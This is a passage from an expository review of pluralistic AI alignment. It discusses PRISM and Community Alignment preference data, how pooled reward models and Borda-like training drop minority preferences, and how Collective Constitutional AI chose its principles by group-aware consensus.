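In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues asked whether different people raise different topics. They used software to group the opening messages by meaning, which assigned 70% of them to 22 topics, such as abortion, job search and travel. For each topic, they used a regression to estimate how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth, holding the type of conversation constant.

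Of the resulting coefficients, 11% were significant at the 1% level. Chance would produce about 1% if identity had no influence, so identity does influence the topics people raise, but unevenly. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, women and non-binary people raised gender more often than men, and Americans raised abortion more often than people from any other region. Most coefficients show no clear difference, although the regression could easily miss one for groups as small as PRISM's Asian participants.

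The researchers also looked for nearly identical messages and found 273 groups of them. In 84% of these groups, the people who wrote them were at least as mixed in background as expected by chance. Fourteen people asked "Does God exist?", seven of them religious and seven not. Some groups were less mixed, such as white Americans asking about gun laws and people in Australia and New Zealand asking about treaties on indigenous rights. A dataset with one or two participants from a country will rarely include local subjects like these, which matter a lot to the people they affect.

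The type of conversation influenced topics much more consistently. When given no guidance, people asked about recipes, films and holidays, while in the other two types they discussed religion, family relationships and war. A developer that relies on ratings from ordinary use will therefore learn little about contested values in any population, however many users it has.

### How much the regional rankings can bear

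The second case study ranked models by people's preferences. Kirk and colleagues counted the contests between each pair of models, treating scores within five points of each other as a tie. They then imagined someone who starts with one model, is offered a randomly chosen challenger, and switches to it with a probability equal to the share of contests the challenger won. A model's score is the share of time this person spends with it over many rounds. The analysis covered 1,246 participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation.

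The rankings varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, llama-7b fell seven places among participants born in Asia, mistral-7b rose seven among those born in Africa, and palm-2 fell four in the United States. These shifts may not mean that Asians and Africans want different things from AI systems, because the groups are small. The same study found that random samples of 100 people gave unstable rankings, with collective preference spread fairly evenly over the top ten models. A sample of 100 provides about 14 contests per pair of models, and a sample of 50 provides about seven.

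A rough calculation suggests that chance alone could produce the seven-place shift seen in Asia. It assumes that the true win rates of the 21 models are evenly spaced from 35% to 65%, so that neighbours are 1.5 points apart. About 50 of the 60 participants born in Asia are likely to have met the condition of equal conversations, and together they would rate each model about 48 times. With that few ratings, a model's measured win rate will typically be about five points off, enough to move it three or four places. The model that moves most will usually move about seven. In the African group, which is about twice as large, it will usually move five or six.

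If the models differ more than this in quality, chance moves them less. If their true win rates ranged from 25% to 75%, the largest shift due to chance in a group of 50 would be about five places. So the Asian result might reflect a real difference, but it is poor evidence for one. The African result is somewhat stronger evidence, but it is one of the most extreme results in a search across many models and regions, and it mostly reflects South Africans' preferences. Under the first assumption, a developer would need around 600 people from each region to reduce the typical error to one place.

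Even a reliable shift could come from something other than values, such as the subject of the conversation. The model zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in unguided conversations, and claude-2 did the reverse, so regions with the same tastes would rank the models differently if their participants raised different subjects. Style also affected the scores. Refusing lowered a reply's score by about nine points, using a list raised it by about seven, and each additional hundred characters raised it by nearly three. These and a few similar features explain only about 6% of the variation in scores. The rest comes from content, the participant and noise, in unknown proportions.

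### Whose ratings choose the model

In the third case study, Kirk and colleagues tested how well a model chosen by a limited group suits everyone else. They repeatedly drew groups from the American sample, selected the existing model that each group had rated highest on average, and measured how other people had rated that model. Some groups were representative samples of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people. Others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people, or 100 people aged 45 or over. A second version used how often people chose a model instead of the scores they gave it. Results were similar in the British sample.

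Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that served the population badly. A group of 100 men also picked models that served the whole population worse than those picked by a representative group of 100. Groups of 100 white people appeared to pick models that served the whole population better than representative groups did, but non-white people ended up worse off.

An example shows how this can happen. Suppose 70% of a population is white. White people give model A an average of 70 and everyone else gives it 55, while both groups give model B 65. Across the population, A averages 65.5 and B averages 65. A group of white raters will nearly always pick A. A representative group of 100 raters sees almost no difference between the two and will often pick B by chance. The white group's choices therefore give the population a slightly higher average, but whenever it picks A, non-white people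 get a model they rate ten points lower than B. Anyone who compared the two ways of choosing raters by average welfare alone would prefer the all-white group, even though its choices harm the minority.

The result is tentative. Kirk and colleagues warn that the samples are too small to be representative on characteristics the researchers did not measure. The American sample also still had too many white people after rebalancing, so the "whole population" in the simulation overrepresents white people's preferences. The groups chose among models that were already trained, and training a new model on each group's ratings could have different effects.

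No model was the favourite more than 45% of the time when it appeared with up to three others. Kirk and colleagues take this as a reason not to expect one model to satisfy everybody. They are probably right, but the 45% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure would be the same if everyone had identical tastes and the best model gave the best reply in 45% of conversations. The differing scores for identical replies are more direct evidence of disagreement.

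### What people say they want and what they reward

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, examined why PRISM participants' survey answers were only weakly related to their later ratings. They reanalysed 29,347 replies to opening messages, comparing only replies that the same person had received to the same message. Features the survey did not cover, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as closely related to ratings as text measures designed to match the qualities in the survey.

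The survey answers did carry some information. People who gave a quality high priority favoured replies from models that other participants had found strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on the text measure of that quality. Someone who asks for informative answers, for example, may recognise one, but the request does not tell a developer what to change in the text. Concrete feedback was more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer ones gave it more.

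The general questions still bring out concerns that single ratings miss. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared PRISM's survey texts with annotators' reasons for individual judgments in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Words about fairness appeared in 11.5% of the PRISM texts and 0.7% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. Words about tone appeared in 25.5% of the PRISM texts and 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 reasons. The two datasets involved different people and tasks, so the wording of the question may account for only part of the gap. But a developer who collected only reasons for individual choices could easily conclude that hardly anyone cares about fairness.

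PRISM is much less informative about individuals than its detailed profiles suggest. When Chen and colleagues predicted choices held back from their model, information about the person improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved it by 1.11 points. Participants did differ consistently in how they weighted some features, especially length, but half of them had held six conversations or fewer, too few to measure their individual weights well.

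A follow-up study supports the same conclusion. *PRISM-X* (Chen et al., 2026) returned to 530 of the participants two years later and found that fine-tuning a model on one person's ratings was only marginally better than fine-tuning it on everyone's. In the earlier example about direct and cautious answers, much of the possible gain came from knowing what each user wanted, but half a dozen conversations per person have so far provided little of that gain.

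### Why the responses have to differ

The models in PRISM are now several generations old, so the rankings are of little practical use. Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep replies to 50 words. Most models exceeded this limit, and the average was 89 words, but the dataset has few of the long answers people now often receive, and so little evidence on whether a population wants them. Newer models and longer replies would fix both problems. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that developers had already tuned these models to particular norms, so participants could not show a preference for behaviour that no model offered. Newer models and longer replies would not necessarily fix this.

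*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the four replies a rater chooses from are all secular, a religious rater can only pick the best secular reply, and the dataset records one more vote for secular consolation.

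The researchers first surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to measure the gap between what people want and what models offer. The polling firm YouGov recruited samples nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests and gave each respondent 20 of them, translated into the local language. For each request, respondents chose among four replies. Two leaned towards opposite ends of a scale of values, one was balanced, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from Meta's Llama 3.3.

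Most of the requests tested people's preferences on one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. In all five countries, people's choices spread widely around the middle of both scales.

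The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, all of them gave almost exclusively secular, self-expressive answers, a combination that covered only 41% of the human preference scores. When a model independently produced four replies, on average at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases, and at least one expressed survival values in 30%. Raising the setting that makes a model's wording more random did not reliably make the values more varied. The models leaned less strongly towards secular, self-expressive values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some moved towards traditional values in Hindi. These figures are approximate because the model GPT-4o classified the replies, and it had agreed with the researchers' own labels 80 to 91% of the time.

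Suppose that 60% of a population would prefer a religious reply, but only 15% of the sets of four contain one. Religious replies can then win in at most 9% of sets, and a developer who counts wins will think the preference is rare. Recruiting more people would not change that figure. An analyst could find the correct 60% by looking only at the sets that contain a religious reply, but would have to discard 85% of the ratings.

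Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to ask one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", instead of drawing the four independently. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because a reply of one kind makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply from 30% to 53%.

They also tested how this affects training, using PRISM's opening messages. A judge model, told to favour one end of a scale, chose the winning reply in each set. The researchers used these choices to adapt two Llama models by four methods, then checked whether the adapted models leaned further towards the chosen values than the originals did. With PRISM's own replies, which came from 21 models, the adapted models won only about half of the comparisons, close to chance. With replies that a single model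 wrote to be diverse, the models adapted by changing their weights won about 70 to 90%.

This test shows that even a rater who consistently favoured traditional values could have taught these models little by choosing among PRISM's replies. It used no human ratings, so it does not show what PRISM's participants wanted. The same judge picked the winning replies and graded the adapted models, which might inflate the results. But it did both for every set of replies, so this overlap can't easily explain the difference between the sets.

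This remedy has a limit that matters for underserved populations. Zhang and colleagues argue that models have learned about diverse values but do not express them by default. That is plausible for religious tradition and economic security, on which there is plenty of text, but less plausible for the customs of a small community that has published little. A model asked for four diverse replies can only vary what it has learned, so someone from the community may need to write one of them.

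### Community Alignment and other recent datasets

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build a dataset, Community Alignment, with annotators from the same five countries. The annotators came from a data-labelling platform and were separate from the 15,000 survey respondents. In each conversation, they chose among four replies to the opening message, three deliberately varied and one ordinary. The researchers supplied some of the opening messages, and the annotators supplied the rest.

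| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 473 people (US, UK) | 2,215 people (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) |
| Conversations per person (median) | 6 | 26 |
| People who rated the same opening message | Usually one | At least 10, for 2,582 messages |

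The last two rows address weaknesses in PRISM. With 26 conversations per person, researchers have a better chance of learning what an individual wants. When ten or more people judge the same replies, their disagreement can't come from having asked about different things. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which could help researchers separate a preference for an answer's values from a preference for its layout.

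The gain for underserved populations is narrower. There is now far more preference data from Hindi and Portuguese speakers, but the dataset includes no country in Africa or Southeast Asia, and within India it covers only Hindi and English. Unlike the YouGov survey, the balanced subset does not match the population on education or region, and a labelling platform is unlikely to reach people who are rarely online. Each person supplied about 65 comparisons on average, so the dataset contains far fewer independent opinions than comparisons.

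Researchers who reuse the data can also lose some of the information it captured. *PALMs* (2026) trains a separate model for each of the five countries on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, with 192,696 pairs for India and between about 92,000 and 106,000 for each of the others. A small model first translated everything that was not in English, to hold language constant and make the comparison between countries fair. But an annotator may have preferred a Hindi reply for its form of address or level of politeness, some of which have no English equivalent.

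The French government's *compar:IA* (2026) is a public website that collects people's requests to language models and their preferences between the replies. Most of the data is in French. The project team plans to add European languages that existing datasets neglect, aiming for tens of thousands of requests and votes in each, and anyone could reuse the software for other languages. The team also plans to ask users optional questions, such as how familiar they are with AI. Until a site of this kind collects information about its users, its votes show only the preferences of whoever visits, and developers can't check whether any community within a language wants something different.

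*PLURAL* (2026) builds its preference data from an existing survey and recruits almost no raters. It takes answers from the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries, and uses a language model to turn them into realistic situations, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. The first release has about 500,000 of these situations for 20 countries. Training on them brought models up to 27.7% closer to the target countries' survey profiles than strong alternatives did. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting replies more representative of their national values.

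This approach combines better sampling than any crowdwork platform offers with the format that training requires, and the human test suggests that the result is more than an artefact of the survey. But generating more examples adds no information about the population, as with simulated respondents. The survey covers God, family and work, so any link between someone's answers and the tone they would prefer in a medical reply is a model's guess. Countries outside the survey have no answers to convert, and some minorities within it have too few.

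## What pooled training does to minority answers

A developer can recruit people from a minority and record their preferences accurately, but still end up with a model that doesn't reflect those preferences. They get lost during training, which combines everyone's choices into a single score.

### How ratings become behaviour

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b* depends only on the scores that the model gives them, *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*):

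$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2.2 points higher has a 90% chance. The developer adjusts the scores so that these chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible, then trains the language model to write high-scoring responses, with a penalty for straying from its original behaviour. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula.

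The formula has no term for who is choosing. Suppose 90% of a population prefer response A to response B by 1 unit, and 10% prefer B to A by 20 units. If each person's less preferred response is worth 0, A is worth 0.9 per person on average and B is worth 2.0. But each comparison records only which response a person prefers, so A wins nine comparisons in ten and the formula gives it a lead of 2.2. A would get the same lead whether the minority preferred B by half a unit or by a thousand. More ratings would only make the estimate of 2.2 more precise.

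Training the language model can then widen the gap. Fully optimizing the usual objective multiplies the model's odds of answering A over B by e^(2.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model would give A nine times as often with β at 1, which matches the population, but 81 times as often with β at 0.5 and about 3.5 billion times as often with β at 0.1. A population split 90 to 10 can therefore get a model that almost never answers B.

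Real choices are noisier than this, so they carry a little information about how strong people's preferences are. If each person's choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula, people in the majority would pick A only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, while the minority would nearly always pick B. A would still win, but with 66% of comparisons, and its lead would shrink to about 0.65. Raising the minority's preference from 20 units to 200 would make no difference.

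It is sometimes fairly obvious that an answer matters more to one person than to another, even if nobody can measure one person's 20 units against another's 1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly improves its answers for most users and badly harms the students who need the money. Siththaranjan et al. also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The strongest preference shouldn't always decide the answer, but a developer who has only comparisons can't distinguish a student who needs a grant from someone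 who is just particular about answers.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed. They proved that pooled Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score equal to the average chance that a response beats another one drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is compared equally often.

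Borda count can favour a minority's first choice over the majority's. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people prefer red to green and green to blue, while three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red wins seven of the pairwise votes, blue six and green two, so a model trained on them would favour red, although three of the five people like blue best. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with deep support. Here that helps the smaller group, because everyone ranks red first or second.

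A group of 10% would lose, because with these three options red wins only if its supporters are more than a third of the population. Adding more options that everyone ranks below red would help them. With nine such options instead of one, red's supporters would need to be only a little over 9% of the population, because red would win every comparison against all nine. The outcome for a minority therefore depends partly on which poor responses happened to be in the comparison, which has nothing to do with anyone's values.

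Raters can also exploit this. If the three people who like blue claimed to prefer green to red, red would drop to four votes and blue would win with six. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of manipulation and the loss of rare but important preferences among the failures to expect from Borda-like training.

A better way of fitting the same comparisons would not solve the problem, because Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average value when people's departures from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every response. That is a reasonable assumption for careless clicking, but not for a religious question on which a whole community departs from the average in the same direction.

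Scores on a scale contain more information, and a model fitted to predict them by least squares converges on their average. But the raters have to use the scale in the same way, and PRISM's participants did not.

Pooled reward models' scores also don't show when a question is contested. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the models scored two responses about as far apart when annotators disagreed as when annotators agreed, even after training on every annotator's label.

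Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore propose learning a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the reward model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the chance that *a* beats *b* becomes

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide distribution marks a response that people value very differently. They tested the idea on a dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The share of variation in scores that the text itself explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method did detect the conflict.

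They then judged each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution instead of its mean. On prompts designed to extract harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A second version of the method, which estimates the probability of each of several score levels, did so 13% of the time and was two points less accurate about helpfulness.

The conflict in this test came from two sets of instructions, which split the data far more cleanly than most differences between communities would. The method also can't recover how strongly people feel from comparisons of A and B alone. A 90% win rate is equally consistent with a mean lead of 1.3 and a combined standard deviation of 1, or a mean lead of 13 and a combined standard deviation of 10. Comparisons with other responses help to distinguish these cases, but they still don't identify who holds the minority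 view.

### Training for the worst-off group

If the developer knows which group each rater belongs to, training can give extra weight to the group the model fits worst. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) does this, and because protecting one group can worsen the average, it also offers a compromise:

$$L = (1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g L_g + \chi \max_g L_g$$

Here *L*<sub>g</sub> measures how badly the model predicts group *g*'s comparisons, μ<sub>g</sub> is the group's weight, and χ sets how much the worst-fitted group counts beyond its share. In the 90/10 example, with weights equal to population shares, A's lead falls from 2.2 when χ is 0 to about 0.7 when χ is 0.25, and disappears once χ reaches 0.44. A model that began by giving A and B equally often would then keep doing so, for an average value of 1.45, which is higher than the 0.9 from always answering A.

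This method needs no information about the user, so it can't stereotype anyone when the model is in use. But *L*<sub>g</sub> measures fit to comparisons, which still don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. If the minority preferred B by only 1 unit, the method would produce the same even split, which would be worth 0.5, less than always answering A. The developer also has to name the groups in advance, so an unnamed community inside a larger group gets no protection. A group whose own members are evenly divided will fit badly whatever the model does, so training can concentrate on a divided group instead of a neglected one.

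### Conditioning on a group or a profile

If a model has information about people, it can instead give them different answers. Suppose a community makes up 12.5% of the population and 60% of its members prefer B, so it contains three quarters of all the people who do. Answering B in this community and A elsewhere is worth 2.35 per person on average, more than any single answer for everyone. But this stereotypes people, even though the statistics are correct. The 40% of the community who don't prefer B get it because their neighbours do, and people outside the community who prefer B still get A.

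*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluation represents each group by its most common answer, which repeats the 90/10 problem by ignoring minority answers within the group. It also argues that a score for matching a group's opinions doesn't measure what else the conditioning changed. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that group models need stable, coherent groups, which real users may not form. It proposes a small set of reward models that needs no group labels.

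*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) builds a reward model for each country. It scores the country's comparisons with a global reward model, discards those where the global model agrees with the country's preference, and trains on the rest. It gives less weight to the comparisons with the strongest disagreement, because these might make the country's model too biased. Some of these comparisons will be mistakes, but the size of the disagreement doesn't distinguish them from cases in which the country differs most from everyone else.

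Tests on PRISM suggest that a profile adds little. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, predicted the choices of PRISM participants, keeping only comparisons on which several AI judges disagreed. Guessing would be right half of the time. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Method | Information about the user | Accuracy |
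| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model as judge | None | 52.8% |
| The same, with demographics | Age, gender and so on | 54.1% |
| The same, with a written persona and examples | Past choices | 55.2% |
| PAL (mixture of typical preferences) | Past choices | 54.2% |
| Group Preference Optimization | Past choices | 56.5% |
| Variational Preference Learning | Past choices | 58.2% |
| Pooled Bradley–Terry model | None | 64.3% |
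| The same, with a written persona | Past choices | 63.1% |

The pooled model had an advantage because it trained on the full dataset, while the methods in the middle of the table trained on a filtered part of it. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of plentiful data than for the merits of pooling. But adding a persona to the pooled model did not help either, and with the largest Llama model, adding demographics did not make the judge more accurate. Chen and colleagues found that adding demographics and experience with AI to a pooled model lowered its accuracy by 0.55 percentage points.

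People's own judgments show the same pattern. The returning participants in *PRISM-X* saw a reply from each of four models and picked one without knowing which model wrote it. They chose the model trained on their own ratings 32% of the time, the one trained on everyone's ratings 28%, an ordinary Llama model 22%, and a Llama model prompted with a description of them 18%. The prompted model ranked last mostly because its replies were shorter. A larger model might make better use of the description.

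*PRISM-X* found no sign that training on people with conflicting preferences made the model worse for the average participant. But all of these figures are averages, which can hide harm to a minority. In the 90/10 example, a pooled model predicts 90% of choices correctly but gets every minority choice wrong, and a method that fixed this for half of the minority would raise overall accuracy by only five percentage points. A small average gain from personal information could therefore reflect a large gain for a few people.

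### Borrowing from larger groups

Hierarchical models use the same compromise as multilevel regression does in surveys. They estimate a group's preference as

$$\hat\theta_g = \omega\,\hat\theta_{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\,\hat\theta_{\text{pool}}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where τ² is the variance between groups and *V* is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate. *V* shrinks as ratings accumulate, so the group's own data gradually take over.

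Suppose support for direct answers is 50% overall, groups typically differ from that by 10 points, and *V* is 2,500 divided by the number of raters, in squared percentage points. If true support in one unusual group is 80%, the model will on average estimate it at 54% with four raters, 65% with 25, and 74% with 100. Pulling estimates toward the overall average reduces the total error across all groups, but increases it for groups that are both small and unusual, as many underserved populations are.

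The same arithmetic applies to individuals. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a line for each PRISM rater that converts a shared reward model's score into that person's rating, then pulled each line towards the average line. Using one line for everyone predicted ratings with a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100. Separate lines reduced the error to 23.7, and pulling them towards the average reduced it to 23.3.

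With about three ratings per person, the compromise did worse than the shared line, but with five or more it did better. Separate lines needed 20 ratings per person to do as well as the shared line.

Most of Raj's gain came from adjusting for how generously or harshly raters score, which is not a difference in values. The correction leaves the order of responses the same for almost every rater, so the model picked the right response in 68.3% of pairs with or without it. It made predictions worse for 28% of raters. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters, whom the method pulls hardest towards the average if they supplied few ratings.

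Other work also finds that one person's choices are too few to use alone. *EXACT* (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of ten PRISM users, with about 20 comparisons per person. Average accuracy was between 50% and 59%, depending on the underlying model. *LoRe* (2025) instead treats each person's preferences as a mixture of a few shared patterns, so a new user's choices only have to determine the mixture. Its accuracy rose steadily with more examples per person, while two of the methods in the table, PAL and Variational Preference Learning, barely improved. PRISM supplied fewer than four examples per user in that test.

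Ryan and colleagues also tested the effect of additional choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points per additional choice between two and 15 choices, and five were enough to beat a judge with no information about the user. Chen and colleagues found no clear rise in accuracy in PRISM as participants had more conversations. PRISM participants made many of their choices within the same conversation, so 15 choices there cover fewer subjects than on Chatbot Arena.

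Some results reported on PRISM rely on synthetic preferences that its participants did not give. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) added such preferences to the dataset for its test, so its results are weak evidence about how well the method works for real people.

If hardly anyone in the training data held a community's view, no mixture of the shared patterns will produce it, however many choices the user makes. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) starts from a language model's guess about the individual, which could help when there are no similar users to learn from. But for an underserved population, that guess has the same weakness as a simulated respondent.

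### Asking the user

In the 90/10 example, asking each person which response they want and giving it to them is worth 2.9 per person, compared with 2.0 for the best single answer. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as the user's lost time and annoyance amount to less than 0.9 units. It requires no group labels or earlier ratings, and people who differ from their neighbours get what they want.

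*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several ways for a system to ask people about their preferences, such as showing them the most informative comparisons or holding an open-ended conversation about what they want. *PRISM-X* participants rated methods that rely on explicit answers at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer preferences from things like demographics or chat history at 53. A system might not have to ask often, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written about their preferences two years earlier still applied. That figure probably overstates how stable their preferences were, because it is easy to agree with one's own words, and nearly half edited the text when they had the chance.

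Specific questions probably work better than general ones, though the evidence is mixed. Chen and colleagues predicted participants' choices from their written feedback on other conversations, and separately from their ratings of how much they valued general qualities. The feedback did 0.36 percentage points better than the ratings when the researchers combined the ratings with features of the text, but had no clear advantage when they combined the ratings with other participants' impressions of each model. Even the feedback improved predictions very little, so a system that asks one vague question and then relies on the answer will probably gain almost nothing.

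Asking also shifts work onto users, especially those whom the default answer suits least. Someone in the majority can skip the question and still get A, while someone in the minority has to answer it, perhaps in a second language, and may have to reveal their religion or politics to do so. They also have to know that B is possible, and a person who has only received secular advice from an assistant may not think to ask for anything else.

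## Writing an AI system's rules with the public

Ratings and questions to users both deal with one answer at a time. A developer can instead ask people what general rules a model should follow, then train the model on those rules. This lets people ask for behaviour that no model yet offers, and anyone can read the finished rules, unlike the values in a reward model. But a rule only takes effect if enough people support it, and the model still has to interpret it.

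### How written principles change a model

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, trains a model with a written list of principles called a constitution. In the original method, the model answers prompts likely to elicit harmful replies, then criticises and rewrites its answers using the principles. Developers train it on the rewritten answers. The model then writes pairs of responses to more prompts, and an AI judge picks one from each pair according to a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". These choices replace human ratings of harmlessness in preference training, but people still rate helpfulness.

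Editing a few pages of text is much quicker than recruiting thousands of raters. But the AI judge's interpretation of "respectful" in each case comes from the same uneven mix of text and feedback that any other model learns from.

A collective constitution is a set of principles drawn from public proposals and votes. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe is the first language model trained on one.

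### From public statements to a constitution

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults for the project, representative by age, gender, income and region. The company's tools did not track race, so the researchers could not balance the sample on it. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. The researchers expected the filter to cause little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, though hearing of a product is a much lower bar than reading about the technology and discussing it.

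Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. The researchers started with 21 example statements of their own, seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add any. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements.

Moderators cut these to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and any too badly phrased to understand, although they rewrote unclear ones where they could. They also removed proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". Most of this was probably necessary, but participants had no say in it. Removing badly phrased statements is also likely to affect people who write in a second language more than others.

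The researchers then used Polis's standard method to sort participants into opinion groups by their votes alone. It places people who vote alike near one another on a two-dimensional map, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. Here it found two, with 708 and 386 members. (That makes 1,094 people, more than the stated sample of 1,002.)

The researchers scored each statement by group-aware consensus, which multiplies together the estimated agreement rates of all the opinion groups. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. Matching the length made it more likely that their training method would work unchanged, and it let them compare the two documents. The resulting cut-off score of 0.723 was determined by this target length, not by a judgment about how much public agreement a rule should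 have.

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", and six statements about causing harm became three. Merging keeps an idea from gaining influence just because many people typed it, but it also discards a clue to what people care about most.

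### How the consensus score works

For a statement *s* and a set of opinion groups *G*, the score is

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

where each term is the estimated chance that a random member of group *g* agrees with the statement. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group agree. The score is 0.95 × 0.70, or 0.665, so the statement stays out of the constitution, although about 86% of the people in the two groups agree with it. If 86% of each group agreed, overall support would be the same, but the score would be 0.74 and the statement would go in.

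| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Agreement overall | Score | Included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.665 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 95% | 87% | 92% | 0.83 | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | No |

A statement can't reach 0.723 if fewer than 72.3% of either group agree, even if the other group is unanimous. This gives the smaller group far more influence than it would have in a simple majority vote.

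Chance also affects which statements pass. The 275 statements received at most about 140 votes each on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group. If 70% of a group truly agrees with a statement, a sample of 50 voters will typically put the figure six or seven points too high or too low. An error of that size could lift the statement in the first row just above the cut-off.

The score also falls as the number of groups rises. For a statement to reach 0.723 with two equally supportive groups, 85% of each must agree, but with five, about 94% must. A project covering many countries would probably find more than two groups, so it would need a lower cut-off to get as many rules.

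### The majority-rule objection

One objection to voting on rules is that a majority will decide matters that affect other people much more than they affect the majority. Huang and colleagues chose their score partly to guard against this, and it lets a group of about a third of participants block a rule they dislike.

Smaller minorities have much less protection. Suppose 3% of all participants, about 33 people, belong to a community that unanimously rejects a statement, while 95% of everyone else agrees with it. Even if all 33 are in the smaller opinion group, agreement there falls only to about 87%, and the score is 0.83, as in the third row of the table. The community would need to be about 7% of all participants to block the statement, or about 13% if its members were all in the larger group. If the algorithm had placed the community in a third group of its own, the score would have been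 zero. But the algorithm groups participants by their votes on all the statements, so one strong objection will not create a separate group for a community that votes like its neighbours on most subjects.

The score is even less help to a minority that wants to add a rule. Only "agree" votes raise a statement's score, so passing lowers it as much as disagreeing does. Suppose a religious minority proposes a rule about how a model should discuss its dietary laws. If 60% of each group agrees and the rest pass because they know nothing about the subject, the score is 0.36, even though nobody disagrees.

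Anthropic's own constitution contained four principles about not offending people from non-Western cultures or from less wealthy and industrialised countries, but the constitution written with the public contains none. The researchers had shown participants two relevant example statements, "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" and one about prioritising the needs of marginalised communities. Neither is among the final 75 principles, so both presumably scored below the cut-off. A sample of Americans would understandably give this less priority than a company with users around the world. But for a user in Kenya or Indonesia, public participation may have removed a protection that a small group of employees had provided.

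However, majorities don't always neglect minorities. Participants proposed and supported a principle that the AI should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them, which had no close match in Anthropic's constitution. People may be more willing to support a minority whose members they know personally, or which they may one day join, than one they have never met.

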